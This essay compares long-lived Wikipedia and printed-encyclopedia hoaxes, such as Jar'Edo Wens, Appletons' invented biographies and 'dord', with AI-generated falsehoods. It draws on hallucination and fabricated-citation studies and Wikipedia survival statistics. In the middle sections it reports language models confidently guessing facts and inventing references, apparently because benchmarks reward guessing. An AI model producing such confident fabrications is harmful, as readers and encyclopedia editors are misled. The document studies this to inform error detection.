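# What long-lived encyclopedia hoaxes show about how long AI-generated falsehoods will last

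## Encyclopedia hoaxes, AI-generated errors and how Wikipedia checks new content

Volunteers write Wikipedia, a free online encyclopedia that almost anyone can edit. For nearly ten years, its English edition carried an article on Jar'Edo Wens, an Australian Aboriginal god whom an anonymous Australian invented as a prank, according to a Washington Post report that IOL republished.

Since late 2022, when chatbots able to write a passable encyclopedia article came into wide use, false text on Wikipedia has also come from language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. These errors are too recent for any to have lasted a decade. Hoaxes go back to the site's early years, and many have known start and end dates. Their value for predicting how long AI-written errors will last depends on how similar the two are, and on what happens to new text after someone saves it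 on Wikipedia.

### Hoaxes, vandalism and honest mistakes

A hoax is a falsehood that someone makes up on purpose and presents as fact. Wikipedia's guidelines class hoaxes as a "more obscure, less obvious" form of vandalism, which is deliberate damage to the encyclopedia. A hoax is harder to spot than a string of swearwords because it reads like a normal article.

*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016), the main study of Wikipedia hoaxes, separates hoax articles from false statements. A hoax article is about a person, thing or event that never existed, such as Balboa Creole French, supposedly the language of an island in California. A false statement is an untrue claim inside an otherwise genuine article. For example, Wikipedia falsely claimed that people had suspected John Seigenthaler, a real journalist, of involvement in the Kennedy assassinations. Some cases are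 borderline. A Glasgow call centre worker wrote an article about himself as a highly decorated army officer, and Kumar and colleagues count it as a hoax article because the worker was real but the officer he described was not.

The researchers studied only hoax articles because they could search for the flags that editors put on suspect articles. Wikipedia had no way to tag a single false fact in a mostly correct article. The best figures on hoaxes are therefore for entirely invented articles.

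A false statement can also be an honest mistake, as when an editor misreads a date. Researchers call falsehoods spread in good faith misinformation, and deliberate ones disinformation. Wikipedia's *Field guide to proper speedy deletion* makes a similar distinction. It counts absurd inventions as vandalism only if their creator acted in bad faith, and treats a newcomer's test page as the good-faith counterpart. Kumar and colleagues mention one more category, "bullshit" in the philosophers' sense, where the speaker mainly wants to impress and doesn't care whether the statement is true. An AI-generated falsehood, an untrue claim or invented source written by a language model, is hard to place in these categories because usually nobody set out to deceive, and the person who pastes it into Wikipedia may sincerely believe it.

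### Why language models write falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this happens. "Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood from a model. The paper starts with pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text which strings of words are likely. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but a little-known person's birthday follows none. If the training text gives the date once or never, the model has almost no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. But it has learned well that a sentence beginning "She was born on" continues with a date, so it produces one.

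Kalai and colleagues turn this into a proof. Imagine a yes/no test on a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors, with the model's own probabilities used to sort one from the other. Then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is a measure of how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which tends to be small after pretraining. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because there are so many wrong dates for each right one. Sorting them is close to coin-tossing, so the bound on errors in writing is high. A related result is easier to picture: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The training text itself can be free of errors and this still holds.

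A model that always answered "I don't know" would escape the bound, and later training could in principle push models toward that answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often hasn't because of how models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. Developers who tune a model to score well on these benchmarks therefore train it to guess. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

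Developers can change this part, and some have. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining or answering in part, on the questions it fails to get right. The lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the third-lowest is 14%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, gets only 68% of all the questions right. People who paste AI text into an encyclopedia also use various models, including cheap and old ones. The tone of an answer gives little warning that it may be wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, every tested model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy, according to the review *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026).

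Invented sources come about in much the same way. A reference has a regular form (authors, title, journal, year), but nobody could work out the facts in it from a pattern. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. The researchers could find no paper matching the title in 55.4% of about 24,500 answers. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8, which declined to answer about half the time, had the lowest rate, 10.2%.

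Even when a model named an existing paper and gave a working identifier for it, the author list was correct only about half the time. In the incorrect lists, the model had typically kept the real first author and made up the rest. A volunteer who checks only the title and the first author would accept such a reference.

The evidence is mixed on whether web search reduces fabricated citations. The study above suggests that looking references up in a database may help, but *GhostCite* (2026) found no consistent effect from online search. It tested 13 models, and between 14% and 95% of citations were invalid.

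Someone who misremembers a name and asks a chatbot for an article about it could get a hoax article without anyone intending one. The nearest evidence comes from *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which asked language models about more than 60,000 nonexistent things, with names made by recombining pieces of real ones. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly treated an invented technical term as real about 6% of the time when asked whether it existed, and about 42% of the time when asked what it meant, a question that assumes the term exists. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, placed the nonexistent "Delta Air train crash" in North Tarrytown, New York. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often avoid this error, probably because the search finds nothing.

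### From creation to deletion

Since January 2006, users have needed an account to create a Wikipedia article. A new article joins a list that experienced volunteers check, a process called patrol. According to Wikipedia's help page for new authors, patrollers look at whether the article conforms to the site's core content policies and pick out unsuitable material. They can pass the article, ask for improvements or propose deletion.

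Most pages get this check quickly. Kumar and colleagues found that patrollers reached 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day. A volunteer who clears a page that fast is very unlikely to have looked up its sources in a library. The remaining pages also pile up. In its report on Jar'Edo Wens, The Washington Post counted 5,476 unreviewed pages, the oldest 111 days old. The Signpost (2022), the Wikipedia community's newspaper, complained of too few capable reviewers and an "untenable" backlog.

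Wikipedia's software blocks search engines from listing a new article until a patroller approves it. Engineers describe the details in a 2026 bug report, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reviewed new articles not indexed on Google*. The block ends when the article is 90 days old, even if no one has reviewed it. It never applies to articles by "autopatrolled" users, whom the community trusts enough to exempt from patrol.

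Wikipedia checks later edits to an article less strictly than new pages. A false sentence that someone adds to a ten-year-old article doesn't go through new-page patrol. On English Wikipedia, most edits go live immediately without anyone's approval, although volunteers watch the stream of recent edits and a public history records each one. German Wikipedia holds new edits in a queue until an experienced editor has looked at them.

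Anyone who doubts an article can flag it as a suspected hoax by adding a template, a snippet of code that displays a warning. Editors then discuss the evidence, and some flagged articles turn out to be genuine and stay. If editors decide against the article, an administrator, a volunteer with extra powers, deletes it. Under Wikipedia's deletion policy, this removes every earlier version along with the current one. Wikipedia's criteria for speedy deletion let administrators skip the discussion in a limited set of cases, including blatant hoaxes. Of the flagged articles that administrators eventually deleted, 88% were gone within a day of being flagged. The time between patrol and flagging varies more, and Kumar and colleagues define a hoax's survival time as this period.

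False statements in genuine articles end more quietly. Someone edits the sentence out, and the old version stays in the page history.

### The sourcing rule and its gap

Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, requires that readers be able to check that a claim comes from a reliable published source. Volunteer editors don't have to establish that the claim is true, and their own certainty doesn't count as support. When a claim needs a citation, the editor who adds it must provide one inline, as a note attached to the sentence that points to a source directly supporting it. Anyone may remove the claim if that citation is missing. Citations are required only for quotations, contentious claims about people living or recently dead, and anything that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge, so a dull invented detail can go unsourced.

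Once an editor has supplied a source in good faith, anyone who wants the claim removed must name a specific problem, for instance that the source is unreliable or doesn't support the sentence. Editors also may not reject a source merely because it is behind a paywall or exists only in print. Both rules are sensible, since without them a stubborn editor could remove any claim whose source he or she hadn't read. But they also mean that a citation protects a sentence until somebody checks the source. An editor who checks and finds no support can remove the sentence or tag it "failed verification", but no step between creation and deletion requires anyone to check.

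This is close to ideal for an invented reference, because the author, journal and year are all in the right places and only a search will show that the paper doesn't exist.

### Who reuses Wikipedia

Mirror sites copy whole Wikipedia articles, which its free licence allows. Google follows a live feed of Wikipedia's edits, and engineers on Wikimedia Phabricator note that a change to an existing article often shows up in Google's excerpts within minutes. Journalists and book authors also take facts from Wikipedia. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, has described the worst hoaxes as those that last a long time, draw many readers and end up in credible news media. Kumar and colleagues repeat a report that people travelled to Balboa Island to study its imaginary language.

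Language models draw on encyclopedias too. Developers trained the model OLMo-7B on Dolma, a collection of more than three billion documents that includes encyclopedic text. Jung and Gonen used the same collection to check that their invented names had no recorded use. Many chatbots also search the web as they answer, so a false entry can reach their users through old training data or through a live page. Wikipedia, its copies, open databases and the open web make up a knowledge commons, a shared stock of reference material that everyone may reuse, and an error in one part can turn up in the others.

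A false claim can also come back through circular citation, in which a publication copies the claim from an encyclopedia and an editor later cites that publication as proof. Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids citing Wikipedia, its mirrors or publications that rely on it. To follow this policy, an editor has to know where a publication got its facts, which publications often don't disclose.

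### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Hoaxes may help us understand AI-generated falsehoods because both look like proper entries. Kumar and colleagues asked people to pick out the hoax from pairs of real and hoax articles without looking anything up, and people tended to trust good formatting. Language models supply headings, an even tone and tidy references by default, and Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing warns that polished AI text may have deeper problems without any surface defects. The same volunteers also check both kinds of falsehood under the same sourcing rule. If a hoax lasted because nobody opened its sources, an AI-written error with an equally respectable footnote could last for the same reason.

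The comparison between hoaxes and AI-generated errors is weaker on intent, authorship and volume. Hoaxers choose their subjects, and some plant mentions of them in advance. Kumar and colleagues found that anonymous users, who may well have been the hoaxers, had referred to hoax subjects in other articles shortly before the hoaxes appeared. Some hoaxers also leave a joke that can give the hoax away. AI-generated errors have neither the planted mentions nor the jokes, and it isn't obvious which difference matters more to how long they last. Authorship probably helps AI-generated errors last longer. Hoaxes tend to come from accounts registered for the purpose, which gives patrollers a reason for suspicion, whereas a trusted, long-standing editor can paste in a chatbot's mistake in good faith.

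The volume of AI-generated text strains the whole system of checking. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* said that bogus text is now quick to generate and that volunteers need an equally quick way to delete it. Wikipedia now largely prohibits AI-written article text, according to its page *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*. When Topaz and colleagues gave models passages that had been published with a fabricated reference, the models rarely reproduced it and generally made up a different one, so an editor who catches one fake may not find others by searching for copies of it. Many AI-written errors are also single sentences or references inside genuine articles, where patrol doesn't reach. The hoax statistics cover these errors least well because they are built on whole invented entries.

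## Invented entries in printed encyclopedias and dictionaries

False entries also lasted for decades in printed reference works, even though paid staff compiled those works and outsiders could not alter them. Some of the entries were frauds, one began as a clerical error, and another was probably a joke. The largest known case dates from the 1880s.

### The people who never lived in Appletons' Cyclopædia

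D. Appleton and Company published *Appletons' Cyclopædia of American Biography* in six volumes between 1887 and 1889. It covered more than 20,000 people from North and South America, and readers treated it as an authority for decades. Dozens of the explorers, botanists and missionaries in it never existed. Williams (2021), in *Appletons’ Cyclopaedia and a Mysterious Literary Hoax*, gives the example of Rudolf Ingulf von Köln, a "German explorer and sculptor". According to his entry, he discovered gold in California, made a bust of Endymion and wrote a *Kosmographie von Amerika*, and one copy of the book sold for 700 thalers.

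The Jesuit Joseph Cantillon searched all six volumes for invented members of his order. *Some Phantom Jesuits* (Cantillon, 1938) also describes how the editors produced the work, which they started in 1885 and finished in 1889. Cantillon considered this too fast for a project of that size. John Fiske, one of the two general editors, mostly lent his name, and the managing editor, Rossiter Johnson, ran the project with a salaried staff of nine. The publisher paid outside contributors by length, and they could add any notable person they came across in their research. Johnson made sure that each article followed the standard form, but nobody checked whether the content was true.

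The editors sometimes contacted living subjects directly. In May 1886 the other general editor, James Grant Wilson, asked General Nathaniel Banks to write his own entry and perhaps a few about his contemporaries, according to the Special Collections Research Center's library catalogue page, *Appleton's Dictionary of American Biography*. Unlike an eighteenth-century botanist in Peru, Banks could have complained about a mistake.

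The forger seems to have made the entries hard to check. Cantillon noticed that few of the invented people were born or died in the United States, where a reader might look for a tombstone. Their manuscripts were usually said to be lost or in distant archives, such as the French navy department. Many of the details came from real lives. "Antoine Horne" has the same birth and death years as António Vieira, a real Jesuit who fought the enslavement of Indians in the same part of Brazil.

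But the forger was careless. In one entry, a missionary goes to Brazil as a Jesuit in 1536, four years before the order existed. In another, a botanist born in 1720 joins a scientific expedition as its secretary in 1736, when he would have been 15 or 16. An editor could have caught either error by checking one other reference book.

### Three decades to exposure, and no correction

John Hendley Barnhart, the bibliographer of the New York Botanical Garden, first noticed suspicious entries in 1909 while compiling a card index of botanists. *Some Fictitious Botanists* (Barnhart, 1919) reprinted 14 false biographies with comments and named four more suspect entries. One of the 14 was a garbled life of the French naturalist Louis Feuillée, who also had a more or less reliable entry under his own name in the same work.

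Barnhart counted 69 titles, in 125 volumes, that these botanists had supposedly written. No great library owned any of them. Some were real titles with the wording and dates changed, much like the references that language models produce when they keep a real first author and make up the others.

Other researchers then found more false entries. The staff of *Sabin's Dictionary*, a bibliography of books about America, identified 17, two of which Barnhart had already found. Margaret Schindler added 18, mostly under the letter H, in a 1935 library science dissertation. Cantillon listed 44 false entries on Jesuits, eight of them already known, and Barnhart supplied nine more names. Cantillon put the total at 96 in January 1938.

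That count is somewhat too high. Cantillon relied heavily on whether other reference books mentioned a person, and this led to at least one bad mistake. The entry Cantillon called the boldest of the hoaxes was about Antonio de Solís, a real and well-known Spanish playwright and historian. Dobson (1993), in *The Spurious Articles In Appleton's Cyclopaedia of American Biography*, suggested that the case might be unique among encyclopedias. Dobson credited earlier writers with finding 84 forgeries and added four. An online list maintained by volunteers now has 146, plus six suspected ones.

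These totals depend on where people have looked. Before Cantillon, researchers had worked systematically through only two letters, H and V. Cantillon's search for Jesuits comes closest to giving a rate. It found 44 suspect entries and 156 that seemed genuine, so roughly a fifth of the Jesuits in a respected biographical dictionary may have been invented. The rate for the whole work must be far lower, because the forger favoured Latin America and left most other subjects alone.

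Cantillon was sure that the forger was William Christian Tenner, a contributor with a gambling habit who later went to Sing Sing prison for presenting forged letters to publishers. Tenner's name appears among the contributors from the third volume on, and Cantillon's list has no false entries in the first volume, three in the second and 39 in the third. This pattern fits another suspect, Hermann Ritter, equally well, because he also began supplying Latin American articles with the third volume. Williams regards both the author and the motive as unknown. Johnson, who was still alive in 1919, protested to Barnhart that the contributors had been too well paid to bother with fraud. But they were paid by length, which rewarded invention because making up a life takes much less time than researching one.

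At least one later work, the *Catholic Encyclopedia*, copied a false entry. Cantillon found that it took its article on the missionary Rafael Ferrer almost word for word from Appletons', though it used none of the other forgeries. Ferrer was a real person who died in the mountains of what is now Ecuador when local people shook the log bridge he was crossing. The forger added a journey of 3,600 miles, a map, a plant collection and a murderous chief whom Ferrer had forced to give up polygamy. This entry may have got through because an editor who checked whether Ferrer existed would have found that he did.

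The publisher never removed the false entries. In 1900 two revisers went through the whole work to update the entries of people who had died since the first edition. The invented people were all supposed to have died decades or centuries earlier, so the revisers had no reason to check their entries. In 1968, 49 years after Barnhart's article, the Gale Research Company reprinted the original. Gale kept every false biography and printed no warning (Boese, 2002, *Appleton's Cyclopedia of American Biography*).

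### Dord, a word that nobody meant to invent

A "ghost word" is a word that exists only because a reference work printed it by mistake. The best-known American example is "dord", which the second edition of *Webster's New International Dictionary* (1934) defined as a term for density in physics and chemistry.

The entry began on 31 July 1931, when the dictionary's chemistry editor, Austin Patterson, sent in a slip that read "D or d, cont./density". He wanted to add density to the list of words that the letter D can stand for. But the staff typed headwords with a space between each letter, so "D or d" looked like the single word "dord". The original slip went missing, and someone prepared a new one for the printer, adding a part of speech and a pronunciation. The proofreaders missed the mistake.

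On 28 February 1939 an editor noticed that "dord" had no etymology and looked into it. The company sent the printer an order, marked "imperative" and "urgent", to change the plate, and lengthened a neighbouring entry to fill the gap. Corrected copies began to appear in 1940, but other copies from the 1940s still have the word, and it did not disappear completely from new printings until 1947. Philip Gove, who later became the dictionary's editor-in-chief, told the story in the journal *American Speech* in 1954.

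Dord resembles AI-generated falsehoods more than the Appletons' frauds do, because no one intended to deceive. Each person who handled the slip acted reasonably, but each step made the mistake look more like a real word. Once it had a pronunciation, a proofreader could see nothing wrong with it.

### A probable joke and two deliberate traps

Rupert Hughes's *The Musical Guide* (1903) includes a long dictionary of musical terms. The last entry, after "zymbel" (German for cymbal), is "zzxjoanw", pronounced "shaw" and defined as a Māori word for a drum, a fife or a conclusion. As far as anyone knows, Hughes never explained the entry, but it is probably a joke, since "conclusion" is one of the meanings given for the dictionary's last word.

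The entry stayed in the 1912, 1939 and 1954 editions, even though two other editors had revised the last one. Collectors of odd words disagreed about whether the word was real. Charlton and Helene Laird wondered in 1957 whether Hughes was having "his little joke", while Dmitri Borgmann presented it as genuine in 1965. A dictionary of unusual words listed it as genuine in 1974, with a different pronunciation.

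Philip Cohen debunked the entry in the magazine *Word Ways* in November 1976. Māori has no consonant clusters, no syllables that end in a consonant and no "s" or "sh" sound, so "zzxjoanw" is impossible in both spelling and pronunciation. Anyone with a basic grammar of the language could have recognized this in 1903. A pronunciation guide published in 2005 still gave the word as a Māori drum.

Publishers also plant false entries so that they can prove when a rival has copied them. The *New Columbia Encyclopedia* (1975) has an article on Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, a fountain designer turned photographer who supposedly died in an explosion while on assignment for *Combustibles* magazine. The *New Oxford American Dictionary* (2001) has "esquivalience", the deliberate shirking of one's official duties. Both became widely known in 2005 through an article in *The New Yorker*, so Mountweazel had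 lasted 30 years and esquivalience four.

These two intervals don't show how well editors catch errors, because the editors knew from the start that the entries were fake. The Mountweazel entry does suggest that readers seldom challenge an odd entry in a respected book. Esquivalience is weak evidence of this, because people had heard there was a fake word under E and went looking for it.

### Why errors last in print

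The table leaves out the deliberate traps.

| Entry | Printed | From printing to exposure | From exposure to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appletons' false botanists | 1887–1889 | About 20 years to the first suspicion, 30 to publication | Never corrected; reprinted unchanged after 49 years |
| Rudolf Ingulf von Köln | Late 1880s | More than 130 years | Never corrected |
| Dord | 1934 | 5 years | 1 year for the first corrected copies, 8 for complete removal |
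| Zzxjoanw | 1903 | 73 years | No corrected edition known |

These are famous cases that somebody eventually caught, so they can't show how long a typical printed error lasts. Others may still be undetected in library books. The known cases do show that invented entries can last a very long time in professionally edited books, and their details suggest why.

The editors checked the format of entries much more than their accuracy. Johnson's staff standardized the layout of biographies that nobody had verified, and the proofreaders at Webster's saw an entry that lacked only an etymology.

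Readers did little to expose these entries because they had no reason to look them up. People usually consult a biographical dictionary about a name they have met somewhere else, and nobody had met Ingulf anywhere else. A reader who came across him while browsing had no other account to check. The people who caught the Appletons' frauds were mostly specialists who went through entries in bulk. Barnhart was indexing botanists, and Cantillon started at the first page of volume one because the index left out most of the Jesuits. Barnhart also remarked that the false biographies were suspiciously alike. Because they were scattered through six volumes, the resemblance became obvious only when they were put side by side.

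Even after a publisher found an error, correcting it could take years. Dord is close to the best case, since the publisher found the error itself and sent an urgent order to correct it, but it still took eight years to remove the word from new copies. The order did not affect copies already sold, so a 1934 Webster's on a library shelf still defines dord. Similarly, an error in a trained language model usually stays until its developers release a new version.

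There was less reason to correct Appletons'. By the 1930s the newer *Dictionary of American Biography* had replaced it as a source on US citizens, so a corrected edition would have had few buyers. But the newer dictionary didn't cover the Latin American subjects, where the invented entries were.

No one could attach a warning to the books, either. Barnhart published his exposé in a botanical garden's journal, so a librarian in another city who owned the *Cyclopædia* would probably never have seen it.

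## How long false content survives on Wikipedia

Wikipedia readers can flag a false entry as soon as they find it, and the software records when they do. This lets researchers measure how long false entries last across thousands of cases. For printed encyclopedias, where a reader who finds a false entry can only write to the publisher, researchers have a handful of famous cases.

### What happened to 21,218 hoax articles

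The main measurement comes from Kumar and colleagues, who collected 21,218 hoax articles from English Wikipedia that had each gone through patrol, flagging and deletion. Patrol began in November 2007 and the study appeared in 2016, so the data cover about eight years, all before language models could write a passable encyclopedia article.

Editors flagged 90% of these hoaxes within an hour of patrol, which in practice means during patrol. They flagged 92% within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month. About 1% lasted more than a year.

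The table applies these percentages to 1,000 hoaxes. Its last column gives the average detection rate in each period, which is the chance that a hoax not yet caught will be caught in the next hour or day.

| Period after patrol | Still up at the start | Flagged during the period | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 1,000 | 900 | 90% in the hour |
| Rest of the first day | 100 | 20 | 20% in 23 hours |
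| Rest of the first week | 80 | 20 | About 5% a day |
| Rest of the first month | 60 | 20 | About 2% a day |
| Rest of the first year | 40 | 30 | About 0.4% a day |

The last ten hoaxes outlive their first year.

Kumar and colleagues also calculated the odds for a hoax that had already survived its first day. It had a 90% chance of lasting another day, a 50% chance of another month and an 18% chance of another year. Of the 80 hoaxes in that position, about 72 would last the extra day, 40 the extra month and 14 the extra year. (The 14 doesn't quite match the ten in the table because the published percentages are rounded.)

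A new hoax had roughly a 1% chance of lasting a year, but one that survived its first day had an 18% chance. After that, the longer a hoax had been up, the longer it was likely to stay.

### Why the detection rate falls with age

The simplest explanation is that people catch the easy hoaxes first, leaving the harder ones. The detection rate can then fall steeply even if no single hoax becomes harder to catch.

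Suppose that 900 of 1,000 hoaxes are crude, and that editors have a 50% chance of catching each of them on any given day. The other 100 are careful, with a daily chance of 1%. Neither chance ever changes. The detection rate for the whole pool is then

rate = w × 50% + (1 − w) × 1%

where w is the share of crude hoaxes among those still up. At the start w is 0.9, and editors catch 450 crude hoaxes and one careful one on the first day, a rate of about 45%. After five days about 28 crude hoaxes and 95 careful ones remain, so w is 0.23 and the rate is 12%. After ten days there is about one crude hoax left among 90 careful ones, and the rate is 1.5%. By the end of a month only careful hoaxes remain, about 74 of them, and the rate has settled at 1%.

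If there were only two groups of hoaxes, the detection rate would stop falling once the crude ones were gone, but the actual rate kept falling throughout the first year. Hoaxes may vary in difficulty across many grades, which would prolong the decline. Or each hoax may become harder to catch as it ages. This is also plausible, because patrollers check new articles and other volunteers watch recent edits, and an article on an obscure subject is soon neither new nor recently edited.

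The survival curve alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and they have different consequences for AI-written errors. If sorting explains the whole curve, editors will still soon remove a clumsy falsehood that patrol missed by luck. If age itself protects false content, anything that survives the first few days is likely to stay, however clumsy it is.

### How many people read the hoaxes

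Kumar and colleagues counted page views for the 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week. They left out the days around patrol and flagging so that visits by the editors handling the article wouldn't inflate the counts.

Most of these hoaxes had few readers. The median was 3 views a day, compared with 3.5 for genuine articles created on the same days. 86% of the hoaxes had fewer than 10 views a day, and 1% had 100 or more. Over their lifetimes, 375 hoaxes received more than 1,000 views, and 24, or about one in 900 of all the hoaxes in the study, received more than 10,000.

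In the same data, hoaxes with more daily readers tended to survive for less time, but the link was weak (a rank correlation of −0.23, where 0 would mean no link and −1 a perfect inverse one). If every reader had the same small chance of seeing through a hoax, editors would catch hoaxes after roughly the same total number of views, however long that took. Instead, hoaxes that survived longer had more total views. Additional readers sped up detection a little, but far less than in proportion to their number. As with printed encyclopedias, most readers had no particular reason to check.

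### The hoaxes nobody has caught

Like the printed cases, these figures all cover only hoaxes that somebody caught. The 21,218 exclude any hoax that was still up when the researchers collected their data, and such hoaxes are disproportionately long-lived.

Undetected hoaxes would change the figure for long-term survival much more than the figure for the first hour. About 212 of the known hoaxes lasted more than a year. If another 200 of that age were still undetected when the study ended, the share lasting more than a year would be 1.9% instead of the published 1%, while the share flagged in the first hour would fall only from 90% to 89%. The figures for the first hours are therefore reliable, and the 1% is a minimum. Some hoaxes had certainly gone undetected, because Kumar and colleagues found some when they ran their hoax-detecting software over Wikipedia's old articles.

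The study's publication date also limits the survival times it could record, since a hoax written in 2012 could have lasted at most four years by then. Because the researchers identified hoaxes by their flags, the sample excludes invented articles that editors deleted for other reasons, such as having no sources.

*The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) uses a smaller public list of hoaxes that editors discovered outside new-page patrol. Most of them date from 2005 to 2007, and the numbers decline from 2008. New-page patrol, which started in November 2007, probably explains some of the decline. But editors have also had ten fewer years to find a hoax from 2015 than one from 2005, so part of the decline may be due to hoaxes that nobody has found yet.

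Sampling Wikipedia at random is a better way to count standing errors than waiting for editors to find them. The Signpost (2025) describes research that did this with CLAIRE, a tool that uses language models to look for contradictions. The research found that at least 3.3% of the facts on English Wikipedia contradict another fact on the site. The researchers attribute these conflicts to outdated information, human error and editors who don't know what related articles contain. At least one fact in each contradictory pair is wrong, but the other may be correct, so the 3.3% isn't an error rate. It is also of little use for counting hoaxes, because the method can't find an invented person whom no other article mentions.

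### Why the record keeps rising

The article on Jar'Edo Wens, a made-up god, had lasted 9.8 years when it was discovered in March 2015, longer than any hoax then known. On 3 September 2015, editors deleted a hoax article on Jack Robichaux that had lasted ten years and one month, according to Business Insider's *Wikipedia's longest hoax ever gets busted after more than 10 years*. The hoax's creators, Bill Maas and Van Robichaux, were fraternity brothers. They had earlier spent at least two years trying to add a joke to the article on a professional football player also named Bill Maas, but editors removed it every time.

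Two hoaxes found in August 2020 had lasted much longer. The Signpost (2020) reported that an article on a fictitious television show, *The Gates of Saturn*, had lasted 14 years and 5 months, and one on a fictitious mammal, Mustelodon, had lasted 14 years and 9 months. By 2024, when Wikipedia was 23 years old, the record was 19.3 years. An invented biography of a man named Jacob Isaacson, found in February 2026, had lasted 17 years.

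The record for the longest-surviving hoax has risen by about a year per year because editors keep finding hoaxes from the same period, and those hoaxes keep getting older. The creation dates suggest that the rise doesn't reflect a trend toward hoaxes that are harder to detect. Jar'Edo Wens, Robichaux and Mustelodon all date from 2005, *The Gates of Saturn* from early 2006, and the 2024 record-holder from 2004 or 2005. A hoax written in 2010 couldn't take the record before 2029, however good it was.

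None of these record-holders went through patrol as new articles, because they were created before patrol existed. The most famous cases and the 21,218 hoaxes in the main study therefore come from largely separate populations. The Isaacson article is more informative because it must date from 2008 or 2009, when patrol was already running, and it still lasted 17 years.

*seventeen year wikipedia hoax* (2026) plays down the harm in Isaacson's case, since the page drew less than one human view a day (at most about 6,200 in 17 years) and no other article linked to it. The post also argues that Wikipedia's policies have changed so much that such an article wouldn't last an hour today. That is probably true of a typical hoax, but 90% of known hoaxes already lasted less than an hour in the years that Kumar and colleagues studied, and the long-lived ones come from the remainder. According to the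 post, tens of thousands of articles more than ten years old still have no sources. Most presumably just need some attention, but a few may be hoaxes like Isaacson's.

### Errors that researchers planted themselves

Researchers who plant false statements know how many they planted, so they can count the ones nobody catches. These experiments also cover single false sentences in genuine articles, which hoax statistics leave out.

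Alexander Halavais, then an assistant professor, ran an early test of how long false content survives on Wikipedia by adding errors to it himself. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* gives two of them: that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years, and that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing. Halavais expected such obscure errors to last for some time. Volunteers removed all of them within three hours and scolded him for making things up.

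In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), the philosopher P.D. Magnus measured how often editors quickly correct small inaccurate changes. In November and December 2007, he inserted one or two false sentences at a time into articles on philosophers and their works, and gave editors 48 hours to respond. His log, which he published in full in *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, covers 36 of these "fibs". Editors removed 15 and left another three in place but marked them as doubtful. The other 18, half of the total, were untouched after 48 hours.

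Judging by the log, editors don't seem to have removed sillier claims any faster. A claim that a wild dog mauled Kierkegaard as a child lasted two minutes, while a claim that Hegel had run naked through a foyer chanting the Lord's Prayer in Latin lasted nearly eight hours. Two other claims were still up when the test ended, one that Karl Popper considered milking a cow the best preparation for philosophy, and the other that J.M.E. McTaggart's antique collection included the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose.

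When editors responded, their median response time was 2 hours and 15 minutes, and about twice that for less prominent articles, according to Anderson's *48 Hours on Wikipedia*. The log shows that editors caught 16 of the 36 fibs in the first nine hours, but only two of the remaining 20 in the next 39 hours.

Magnus's experiment offers evidence about why detection rates fall. He wrote all the fibs himself, in a similar style and at a similar length, so they varied less in quality than hoaxes by thousands of strangers would, yet their detection rate still fell sharply. Some articles no doubt have more watchful editors than others, so part of the drop could come from editors catching the fibs in closely watched articles first. But the pattern suggests that editors are less likely to see an edit once it is no longer recent.

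The fibs also give a feel for the blind spot in the hoax data. Suppose that Magnus had counted only the 18 fibs that editors caught, as Kumar and colleagues had to do with hoaxes. He could have reported that editors caught 89% of known fibs within nine hours. Measured against everything he had planted, the figure was 44%. (The parallel isn't exact, because editors had years to find the hoaxes and two days to find the fibs.)

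The removals weren't independent. An editor who finds one false claim often checks the same user's other changes. One editor removed the fibs on George Santayana, Norman Malcolm and Thomas Hill Green, each about five hours after Magnus inserted it. Another, who described his work as mostly vandal patrol, removed three more after about 44 minutes each. Magnus had tried to avoid leaving such a trail, but Anderson estimates that 20–25% of the fibs were fixed through this kind of patrol. If Halavais made all his changes from one account, a single suspicious volunteer could explain his result.

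A trail of edits helps expose AI-written errors only when one person adds many falsehoods in a short time, such as by pasting chatbot text into articles on dozens of subjects. Someone who adds one bad paragraph and never comes back leaves no such trail.

Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated the test and reported "surprisingly similar results", while calling the original methods crude. In a post about the repeat, *It took me years to write it* (2023), he relays Jim Hendler's remark that Wikipedia had changed its culture and practices to address at least some early worries. Those changes seem to have done little to get small false claims removed within two days, though a moderate improvement could easily go unnoticed in samples of a few dozen.

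Gregory Kohs, a prominent critic of Wikipedia, put outlandish errors into 31 articles, according to the Washington Post report on the Jar'Edo Wens hoax. After more than two months, about half of the errors were still there, including some on well-read pages such as "Inflammation".

| Experiment | What was planted | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halavais | Obscure factual errors | Until all were gone | All removed within 3 hours |
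| Magnus, 2007 | 36 fibs, mostly about philosophers | 48 hours | 15 removed, 3 flagged, 18 untouched |
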